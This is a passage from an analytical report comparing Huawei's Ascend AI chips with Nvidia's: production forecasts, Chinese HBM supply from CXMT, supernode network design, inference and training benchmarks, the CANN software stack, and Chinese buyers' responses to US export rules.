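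In the aggressive case, Huawei's computing power falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the median case, it starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent. Epoch also estimates about 4 percent for 2026, but with half a million fewer Ascends than the aggressive case. One reason is that McGuire assumes more Nvidia chips than Epoch does, at 6.75 million. Another is that McGuire uses total processing performance, which includes the B300's high FP4 speed and makes it equal to 3.4 H100s, while in Epoch's FP8 comparison it equals 2.3.

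McGuire's 2027 figures assume Huawei will make only 950s that year, but the 960DT is now due in the first quarter. It is twice as fast, but it also has twice as much memory as the largest 950DT, and Huawei is short of memory.

### How quickly CXMT can replace foreign HBM

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, making chips with HBM will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, China asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which suggests that the memory shortage is serious. They estimated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 and more than five million in 2026.

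CXMT has enough ordinary memory wafers but has difficulty turning them into HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* cites a forecast of 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, only 25,000 fewer than the American company Micron. CXMT's stock market listing will also give it new money to expand. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expected the listing to be China's largest for a chip company. However, Tom's Hardware warns that stacking and packaging could limit HBM supply even if CXMT makes enough suitable dies.

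CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecasts 30,000 a month for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. Epoch AI treats each forecast as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026, before most of the new capacity existed. These two adjustments cut Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what twelve months at 30,000 wafers a month would give.

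Most of the wafers also go to waste. CXMT is starting production of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200, at yields of 20 to 30 percent, as Hess reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, explains where the losses occur. About 30 percent of the memory dies work, and 70 percent of the stacking succeeds:

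0.30 × 0.70 = 21 percent.

EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* puts the yield at SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, at roughly 70 percent. At that yield, SK Hynix gets more memory from one wafer than CXMT gets from three.

CXMT started trial production in August, and The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that it was making HBM3E in small quantities. CXMT expects to begin mass production at the end of the year. Its stacks have eight layers, and according to HardverFokusz.hu they perform more like the older HBM3.

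This may not be good enough for Huawei's next training chip. The 960DT is planned to have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, which would match eight of the larger HBM3E stacks, each with 36 GB and 1.2 TB/s. Eight-layer stacks hold 24 GB, so eight of them would provide only 192 GB. Epoch AI assumes a similar compromise for the 950DTs of 2026, with 96 GB instead of 144 GB. Even if the 960DT is ready in early 2027, as planned, Huawei may be unable to sell many at the full specification.

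How much HBM China has actually made in 2026 remains unclear. Epoch's figures imply about 1.5 million stacks that reach finished or failed chips during the year, and Patel and colleagues forecast two million from CXMT. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an analysis of the American controls, gives a much higher best guess of seven million. It calls these dies, but its estimate of 600,000 AI chips works only if they are complete stacks:

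7 million × 0.70 ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000.

Recent reporting supports the lower figures. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, even Epoch's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM may be too high. But Downing also notes that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer, so the estimates may leave out a supplier.

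Huawei also has to compete for HBM with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which want it for their own AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028. Those figures may be too high, since EconoTimes reports that CXMT sent engineering samples of its HBM3E to Cambricon and to Alibaba's chip company, T-Head. Epoch assumes that a second Chinese source, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that the government wants more producers and is pressing CXMT to share its technology with XMC, JHICC and Swaysure.

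### When memory stops being the main difference

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s in 2026, roughly 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects this to grow about eightfold by 2028, to nearly one million, or about 1 percent of the nearly 100 million Nvidia would make.

To find out what limits Huawei, Epoch splits the gap into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

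| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The amount of memory explains most of the gap in 2026. By 2028, CXMT's expansion reduces that part of it sharply, but Nvidia's newer chips do far more with the same memory. The following figures show how many gigabytes each chip has for one H100e of computing power:

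| Chip | GB per H100e |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB version | 190 |
| Ascend 950DT, 144 GB version | 285 |
| Ascend 960DT | 285 |
| Ascend 970 (2025 figures) | 142 |
| B300 | 127 |
| Rubin | 33 |
| Rubin Ultra (Epoch AI's median) | 27 |

Switching from the larger 950DT to the 960DT doesn't help Huawei by this measure, because speed and memory both double. If HBM is the limit, Huawei can build half as many 960DTs, which gives it the same total computing power. The earlier launch date therefore improves Huawei's best chip without necessarily raising that total. The 970 would be the first improvement by this measure, since its planned speed doubles again while its memory stays at 288 GB.

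Epoch says Huawei's constraint will shift from HBM supply toward performance per chip by 2028. Performance per chip does explain a growing share of the gap with Nvidia, but Nvidia's memory advantage of 11 times is still slightly larger than its performance advantage of 9.1 times. HBM also limits the number of chips Huawei can make in Epoch's model through 2028, so twice as much memory would double Huawei's output, though only to 2 percent of Nvidia's.

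Huawei could get more from its HBM by designing chips with less memory and more logic. SMIC probably has enough capacity for this at first, since a tenth of its 2026 capacity could supply dies for about 2.2 million 950s at the yields used earlier. But if Huawei shifted the balance far enough, logic would become scarcer than HBM, and large models would have to be spread over more chips to fit in memory.

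### Would more memory be enough?

If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the same price, the amount of smuggled HBM that Epoch estimates for 2026 would cost between $100 million and $200 million. The 11 million figure is an upper limit, because SMIC and the packaging companies would have to handle eleven times as many chips as they would without the smuggled memory.

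Memory other than HBM is a more realistic way for Huawei to expand. It already accounts for half of the chips in the 2026 estimate. Epoch's forecast of about 1 percent through 2028 leaves these chips out, although they probably use Chinese memory too. Including them changes the 2026 result considerably:

120,000 + 380,000 = 500,000 H100e,

or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output instead of 0.5.

Epoch AI sees no sign in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap that the company will keep making chips with ordinary memory, but Huawei has published no memory specifications for the new 960PR. If that chip also uses ordinary memory, a million of them would add about a million H100e a year, as much as Epoch expects from all of Huawei's HBM chips in 2028. They would suit prefill better than training or decode, so they couldn't fully replace chips with HBM.

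In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies start two million memory wafers a month, well above a published forecast of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, if the Ascend 980 reaches 16 PFLOPS in FP4 with 384 GB of memory. Huawei hasn't published specifications for the chip, so Epoch extrapolated them. That output would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, and less than the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is making in 2026, so even with this much memory Huawei would be more than four years behind in total output.

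Counting memory bandwidth instead of operations more consistently raises Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that, by bandwidth, chips with Chinese HBM will equal 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. Adding the 950PRs and the chips with foreign memory brings Huawei's 2026 total to about 1.15 million H100s' worth of bandwidth, or between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's. This comparison is more useful for decode, which depends mainly on bandwidth.

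### Which assumptions could be badly wrong

The supply of Chinese HBM is the most uncertain input. If CXMT made almost none in 2026, Huawei would lose the 240,000 950DTs that depend on it, which make up only about a seventh of its computing power. A shortfall would do much more damage in later years, when the stockpile is gone and Epoch's forecast relies on better yields. If supply in 2026 instead reached AI Frontiers' figure of seven million stacks, and Epoch's assumptions about packaging and Huawei's share held, Huawei could build over a million 950DTs and raise its total computing power to between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's.

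The 950PR figure is more likely to be too high than too low, since it is a company target and Huawei had only one year to reach it. If Huawei made half as many as planned, its share would drop to about 3 percent. Weak demand is unlikely to cause a shortfall, since Peddie noted an admission that Huawei can't keep up with demand. But any hidden sources of memory would only raise the estimate. Analysts missed the TSMC dies until a teardown revealed them, and HBM is small and valuable enough to smuggle in quantity.

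Errors in the estimate for Nvidia can change the ratio just as much. Epoch's estimate of 5.9 million Nvidia chips, equal to 23 million H100e, implies an average of 3.9 H100e per chip. A B300 counts as 2.3 and a Rubin as 8.8, so if Nvidia made only these two, about a quarter of its 2026 chips would have to be Rubins, which were due only in the second half of the year. If Nvidia made only B300s, its total would be 13.4 million H100e, and even if Huawei made no more Ascends, its output would rise from 3.8 to 6.6 percent of Nvidia's.

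## How Huawei's systems perform in training and inference

Huawei produces so few chips that it needs to get as much work as possible out of each one. It does this mainly by connecting hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips with links so fast that they work much like a single machine, which Huawei calls a supernode or SuperPoD. Nvidia's equivalent is the NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

### Many weaker chips in one machine

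Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, holds 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared it with an NVL72 of Nvidia's GB200 generation. Each Ascend has about a third of the computing power of one of those Nvidia chips, but the supernode has more than five times as many chips:

(384 ÷ 72) × (1 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.8.

The supernode therefore had almost twice the rack's speed in 16-bit formats, 3.6 times its memory and 2.1 times its memory bandwidth. Patel and his co-authors judged Huawei to be a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in systems.

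The table compares 8-bit speeds. The 910C lacks FP8, so its figure is for 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), about 1,500 trillion operations per second.

| System | Chips | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Link speed per chip, each way (TB/s) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | About 580 (INT8) | 0.4 | 2025 |
| Atlas 950, as shown | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1.0 | July 2026 |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | About 8,200 | 1.0 | Planned for Q4 2026 |
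| 960 supernode, as launched | 4,096 | 8,000 | No figure | On sale in 2027 |
| 960 supernode, 2025 plan | 15,488 | About 31,000 | 1.1 | Originally Q4 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 with B300s | 72 | 324 | 0.9 | 2025 |
| Nvidia NVL72 with Rubins | 72 | 1,260 | 1.8 | Second half of 2026 |

One rack of 72 Nvidia Rubins has more computing power than the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 that Huawei displayed in July 2026, according to 董. Huawei needs the full-size version, or the 960, to get well ahead of Nvidia's rack again.

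Even at its reduced size, the 960 supernode matches the full Atlas 950, because it has half as many chips but each is twice as fast. Huawei also plans to join supernodes into clusters of up to a million chips, according to its text in Caijing. A million-chip cluster would use two thirds of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### What the network guarantees

A supernode's performance depends heavily on how well its chips can communicate, not just on how many it has. The best kind of network is non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending to. Engineers check this by imagining the system split in half and working out whether the links between the halves can carry everything that one half can send.

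Both the NVL72 and the CloudMatrix 384 pass this test. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe how Huawei did it. Each server holds eight Ascends and seven small switches. Every one of those switches connects to 16 larger switches in separate racks, and each larger switch has 48 ports, one for each server. The largest system that this design allows is therefore

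48 servers × 8 chips = 384 chips.

Data sent between servers travels at most 3 percent slower than data sent within one, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

Huawei would need switches with more ports or a third layer of switches to connect a 49th server and keep the network non-blocking. A third layer would add switches and optical links for every chip, including those already in the system. Huawei instead chose a hierarchy for the Atlas 950. According to Epoch AI, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighboring chips have the fastest connections, while data sent to a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

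The Atlas 950's link speed of 1 TB/s therefore isn't directly comparable to the NVL72's 0.9 TB/s. It is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive at the far end more slowly. Huawei hasn't published how much data per second can cross the middle of the system, which is needed to judge how good the network is. The machine it showed in July was also only one of the eight groups, so it didn't include the network's top layer, where congestion is most likely.

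Nvidia's systems also have a hierarchy, but it starts at the edge of the rack. Each chip can send 900 GB/s within its rack but only 100 GB/s outside it, and connecting 8,192 Nvidia chips takes 114 racks. Huawei's network could be better for traffic among several hundred or a few thousand chips, if its middle layers are fast enough. Google takes the same general approach, connecting 9,216 of its own AI chips in a network where speed depends on position. Nvidia needs this approach less because its chips are powerful enough to keep most of the heavy communication inside one rack.

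### Why mixture-of-experts models suit supernodes

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In each of its mixture-of-experts layers, a small router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. The system sends the token's data to the chips that hold those experts (dispatch), the experts process it, and the system collects the results (combine).

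When few chips share the work, each must hold many experts and repeatedly read their parameters from memory. Spreading the experts over more chips means that each chip reads less and each expert processes a larger batch of tokens at once. For decode, DeepSeek spread them over 144 Nvidia H800s, with two of these experts on each. Zuo and colleagues used 160 Ascends, with one expert on each of their 320 dies, including some duplicates of the busiest experts.

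The drawback is that every token has to cross the network twice per layer, so a slow network would cancel the benefit. With the experts spread over 256 processors, Zuo and colleagues measured these times:

| Step | CloudMatrix 384 | H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | 152 microseconds | 194 microseconds |
| Combine | 149 microseconds | 360 microseconds |

A second result suggests that the Ascends spend little time waiting for the network. Operators can alternate between two batches, so that one computes while the other communicates. This raised decode speed by up to 35 percent on H100s but only by 6 to 9 percent on the CloudMatrix, where the chips had less waiting time to fill.

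But the H800s had to communicate between servers over a slower network, so the test doesn't show how the CloudMatrix compares with an NVL72. Dispatch speed also fell from 71 to 54 GB/s as the number of processors rose from 8 to 256, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their software scales poorly here. The Atlas 950 will have to keep such traffic among nearby chips, and it will be less suited to work that constantly moves large amounts of data between distant parts of the machine.

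### The cost in electricity and optical parts

The CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much electricity as the GB200 rack. According to Patel and colleagues, it uses 2.5 times as much per operation and 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on the same analysis, gives the per-operation ratio as 2.3.

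Much of the extra hardware is optical. Copper cables are cheap and reliable but work only over short distances at these speeds, so a system of 16 racks has to turn electrical signals into light and back. The modules that do this are called optical transceivers, and the CloudMatrix contains 6,912 of them, or 18 for every Ascend. Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper. In 2022 it announced a system of 256 H100s with a design similar to Huawei's, but never put it into production because the transceivers and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

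Huawei accepted these drawbacks because it had no chip strong enough for a small system. Patel and colleagues argue that the electricity use hardly matters in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. They consider silicon the real constraint. A supernode doesn't ease that constraint, because it needs five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack.

The 960 supernode should waste less. Its new optical units, called Hi-ONE, sit right beside the chips, which shortens the electrical part of the path. Huawei says 5,500 of them replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. TechNode gives 40,000 modules, but Huawei's own number fits the capacities better:

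5,500 × 7.2 terabits per second = 39,600

48,000 × 0.8 terabits per second = 38,400.

Fewer modules also mean fewer failures. Huawei says the system runs twice as long between faults as it would with ordinary modules and is available 99.8 percent of the time, which leaves about 17 hours of downtime a year. These are Huawei's own figures, and the system doesn't go on sale until 2027.

### Measured results in inference

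The most detailed test of an Ascend system comes from Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a company that runs AI models for customers. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They converted the model to INT8, which changed its scores very little. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 71.7 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for DeepSeek's own service.

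They then compared their speeds with published figures for the same model on Nvidia chips. SGLang is a widely used open-source program for serving models.

| Tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |

In this comparison, a 910C does about 90 percent as much work as an H100 in both stages. The higher prefill speed in the abstract, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes work is split perfectly evenly among the experts.

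Zuo and colleagues emphasize efficiency, meaning tokens per second divided by the chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. In prefill, the Ascend's measured result is 3.76 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second. That is better than the H100's 3.18 but below the 3.96 of DeepSeek's test profile, and only the projected speed beats every Nvidia result. In decode, the Ascend comes out ahead of them all, but arithmetic speed is the wrong yardstick there because decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Dividing the decode speeds by bandwidth instead gives

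910C: 1,943 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 607 tokens per second for each TB/s

H100: 2,172 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 648.

The Ascend's advantage in decode then disappears. In its test, the H100 also handled more requests at once and responded slightly more slowly to each user, which tends to raise total throughput, so the two chips are probably about equally efficient.

A chip's output in such tests depends heavily on the required response speed. When Zuo and colleagues required a new token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, each chip could serve only 8 requests at once instead of 96, and its output fell to 538 tokens per second.

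The figure of about 90 percent is well above the 60 percent of an H100's performance that DeepSeek had found for the 910C. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, apply DeepSeek's percentage to the H100's theoretical 16-bit speed:

0.60 × 989 ≈ 593 trillion operations per second,

which is about 80 percent of what the 910C can do on paper. But they also note that H100s reach only 700 to 750 trillion in tests. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds with measured speeds, the 910C managed only 420 to 450 trillion, or less than 60 percent of its theoretical maximum. This second reading seems more natural for a practical test.

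DeepSeek's 60 percent and Huawei's 90 percent can both be right. Huawei's engineers tuned every step of one model for one machine, and their network helps that model in particular. A lab that runs its ordinary code on Ascends should expect a result closer to 60 percent.

The best evidence on the Ascend 950 comes from DeepSeek's live service. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). It also published figures for two hours of operation, which Faisal summarizes in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds. That is too fast for the chips to have processed many such prompts from scratch. DeepSeek probably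 had most of the text cached from earlier requests, so the short wait is weak evidence of the 950's arithmetic speed.

The more telling figure is revenue, at about 118 yuan per card per hour. At that rate a card would earn 111,000 yuan, the price cited for the first 950PR card, in

111,000 ÷ 118 ≈ 940 hours,

or 39 days. Two hours may not be typical, and DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, networks and electricity. Even so, an Ascend that earns this much is a commercially useful chip, however it compares with Nvidia's.

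MiniMax, another Chinese lab, reports that its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, about as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The comparison involves different models, so the result may owe more to M4's design than to the chip. M4 also needs less HBM because it moves part of its working data to ordinary solid-state drives.

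Nvidia's result depends heavily on the software too. In SemiAnalysis tests that Epoch AI cites, the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. MiniMax's figure is close to the lower one.

### How much of the hardware training uses

Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation for weeks and repeatedly exchange results. The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical speed used for the calculations the model requires. The rest is lost to waiting, communication and repeated work.

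In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu Team describes how it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends. It reached an MFU of 30 percent, compared with 18.9 percent in an earlier setup on about 4,000 chips. The speeds it reports agree with this gain:

before: 610,000 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 150 tokens per second per chip

after: 1,460,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 240.

At the higher speed, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 79 days. The team claims that the model is comparable to DeepSeek-R1.

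To achieve this, the team fitted the model to the chip by simulating about 10,000 possible designs and picking the one that ran best on Ascends. It also moved data between servers while the chips were computing, shifted experts between chips as the load changed, and stored intermediate results in the servers' ordinary memory when the Ascends' own memory was full. A lab with an existing model and CUDA code would have to redo much of this work.

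Individual operations on Ascends are already efficient. In 16-bit tests of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, Zuo and colleagues found that an Ascend reached 65.4 percent of its theoretical speed and an H800 reached 66.7 percent. Large INT8 matrix multiplications reached about 80 percent on the Ascend. The Pangu run's 30 percent was lower mainly because coordinating thousands of chips is difficult. Supernodes are supposed to reduce this problem.

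Huawei made its largest claim about utilization in September 2026, when it said that building a 100,000-chip cluster from supernodes of about 4,000 chips, rather than from ordinary eight-chip servers, raises MFU 2.75 times. The result comes from a simulation by a Huawei laboratory, according to the company's text in Caijing, which includes no measurement from a real cluster of that size.

The figure also looks high next to Huawei's explanation. The company says communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in the cluster of ordinary servers. If supernodes removed a full 40 percent, the gain would be

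1 ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 1.7.

A gain of 2.75 times would require cutting the time by 64 percent, so either communication takes far more than 40 percent of the time or the simulation includes other savings. A version of the claim in which utilization rises from 20 to 35 percent, a factor of 1.75, would fit the explanation better, but Huawei's text does not include those percentages.

Simulations also tend to be optimistic. For the Pangu run, the team's simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2, because it assumed ideal conditions. That is fairly accurate for 6,000 chips, but faults and delays become more common in a cluster 17 times as large. And the baseline of eight-chip servers is weak, since Nvidia's customers can build clusters from 72-chip racks.

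### Which models Ascends have trained

Reports that a model "runs on Huawei chips" often mix up three kinds of work. Pre-training creates the model from scratch and normally takes the most computing power. Post-training adjusts the pre-trained model, for example to follow instructions or reason better. Inference runs the model without changing it.

| Model | Training on Ascends | Inference on Ascends | Who reports it |
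|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | All stages | Yes | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 | Attempted and abandoned | No figure | Epoch AI, second-hand |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Part of the training | Yes | Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Post-training by a group that includes Huawei | Yes | Shenzhen city government; Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No figure | Yes, in live service | DeepSeek |
| MiniMax M4 | No figure | Yes | MiniMax |
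| DeepSeek V5 | Planned | No figure | Unnamed industry sources |

DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends is the best-known evidence against the chips. DeepSeek had trained its earlier models on Nvidia chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it couldn't complete a training run on Ascends, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's success with Pangu suggests that the chips could do this kind of work when the developers knew them well and designed the model around them. R2's failure was therefore probably due more to the software and DeepSeek's inexperience with it than to a hard limit in the hardware.

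Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascends to train the model. Huawei said only that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Huawei had every reason to claim as much credit as it could, so its narrower account is more believable than Fortune's.

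Huawei and DeepSeek have been clearer about inference than about training. Huawei said all its supernodes could run V4, although the South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. DeepSeek warned that it would have limited capacity to serve V4 until the second half of the year, when it expected the Ascend 950. The software already worked, but DeepSeek didn't have enough chips.

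In June, a group that includes Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 910Cs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* traces the news to the Shenzhen city government. The group adjusted all the model's parameters, not just a small added set, so the chips had to handle the full training calculation. But 1,000 910Cs match only about 800 H100s on paper, and DeepSeek had already trained the model the group started from. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference and struggling with training.

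Other Chinese companies made similar claims earlier. Blablová and Rahman trace the first to January 2024, when iFlytek reportedly trained its Spark 3.5 model entirely on Chinese hardware. They also found that Chinese developers had used Western chips for more than 90 percent of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. As of mid-2025, Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips, while the largest Western clusters had hundreds of thousands.

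By September 2026, Huawei counted more than 40 models that developers had trained on Ascend chips from the start. It didn't name them in its text, so the count doesn't show how large they are or whether they include the main models of leading labs such as Zhipu.

DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That could provide much better evidence of how well Ascends handle training. If an independent lab pre-trains a leading model on Ascends alone, the R2 failure will look like an early setback. So far, training V5 on Ascends is only a plan, and DeepSeek once had the same plan for R2.

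### CANN and CUDA

CANN, the software that delayed R2, also affects every other use of the Ascend. Like Nvidia's CUDA, it has three main layers: a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that manages memory and schedules work, and libraries of ready-made common operations. Most developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch and don't deal with these layers directly unless their model needs an operation the libraries lack. Someone then has to write a kernel for it, a small program tuned to the particular chip. CUDA has far more kernels because it came out more than a decade earlier.

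Developers moving existing work to CANN have reported frequent crashes, bugs and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman, though Zuo and colleagues call the move "almost friction-free". Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their training code and keep it running, which would hardly have been necessary if the move were easy. Many Chinese companies therefore ran finished models on Ascends and saved their Nvidia chips for training.

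Nvidia improved CUDA partly by working with the leading AI labs, which push its chips to their limits and report what slows them down. Nvidia then fixes the software and accounts for the problem in its next chip. Epoch AI expects Chinese labs to do the same for Huawei, because they are short of chips and have to get the most out of Ascends. Many of these labs also publish their code, so one lab's improvements can help the others.

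There are signs that this has begun. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek added Ascend support to six of its software tools, according to Shan and Patel. One is TileLang, a language for writing kernels. A programmer describes a calculation in TileLang, and a compiler turns it into code for a specific chip. The more kernels Chinese labs write this way, the less they depend on CUDA. DeepSeek's December release went further by including code that schedules requests and manages memory across a whole service.

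New models also reach the Ascend sooner. V4 worked on Ascends and several other Chinese chips on the day it came out. TrendForce reports that only Nvidia had managed this before, and that other chips were typically months behind. PyTorch's website offers a version for Ascends. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and it says outsiders now make up 61 percent of the developers working on it, with more than 5,200 active each month. Huawei chose these figures to show progress, and they measure activity, not reliability, but outside developers had little way to fix CANN while its code was closed.

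Shan and Patel already consider Huawei's software "mature and well developed", and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. But their own tests of the 950PR measured basic arithmetic and memory operations, not the training of a large model, and Epoch AI still places CANN years behind CUDA. The two judgments are easier to reconcile if the software has improved unevenly. DeepSeek has worked hard to make its own models run well on Ascends, and labs with similar designs can reuse that work. A lab that wants to try an unusual design, or train it on tens of thousands of chips, will find far fewer suitable kernels and people who have solved the same problems. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

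## What Chinese and foreign buyers do

A preference for Nvidia among Chinese labs is evidence of a kind that tests can't provide. A benchmark measures one task, but a company spending its own money has to weigh speed, memory, price, electricity, software, delivery times and the risk that supplies will stop. Economists call the information in such choices revealed preference. Suppose an Ascend is worth V_A to a company and costs P_A, while an Nvidia chip is worth V_N and costs P_N. If the company could have had either one and bought the Ascend, then

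V_A − P_A > V_N − P_N.

If it couldn't get the Nvidia chip, the same order shows only that

V_A > P_A.

The Ascend was worth its price, but it may still be much the worse chip.

American law keeps Nvidia's best chips from most Chinese buyers, and their own government has blocked or rationed the weaker ones. It is therefore more useful to look at the prices buyers accept, the work they give each kind of chip, and what happened when both governments briefly let Nvidia sell.

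### How Nvidia lost the Chinese market twice

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 export rules. The chip has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, but Brookings estimates that Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of them in 2024, worth $12 billion to $15 billion. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

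In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had already ordered, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 quarterly filing. Brookings puts the charge at $5.5 billion. In July the department changed course and said it would grant licenses, and Donald Trump later defended the decision by calling the chip "obsolete".

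By then the obstacle was the Chinese authorities, who told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that a few customers in China had received American licenses, but that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, still thought the chip could bring in up to $5 billion in the next quarter, according to a second story in Fortune (2025). It brought in about $50 million. TrendForce reports that Kress said large orders had never materialized because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

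Brookings slightly overstates the case when it writes that Nvidia "never sold any H20 chips" after the reversal. Nvidia sold $50 million worth, but that is less than half a percent of its 2024 revenue from the chip, so the correction hardly affects the argument.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The chips would pass through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The US government cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but by mid-May 2026 none had bought any. Trump said this was "because they chose not to", but the Chinese government made that decision.

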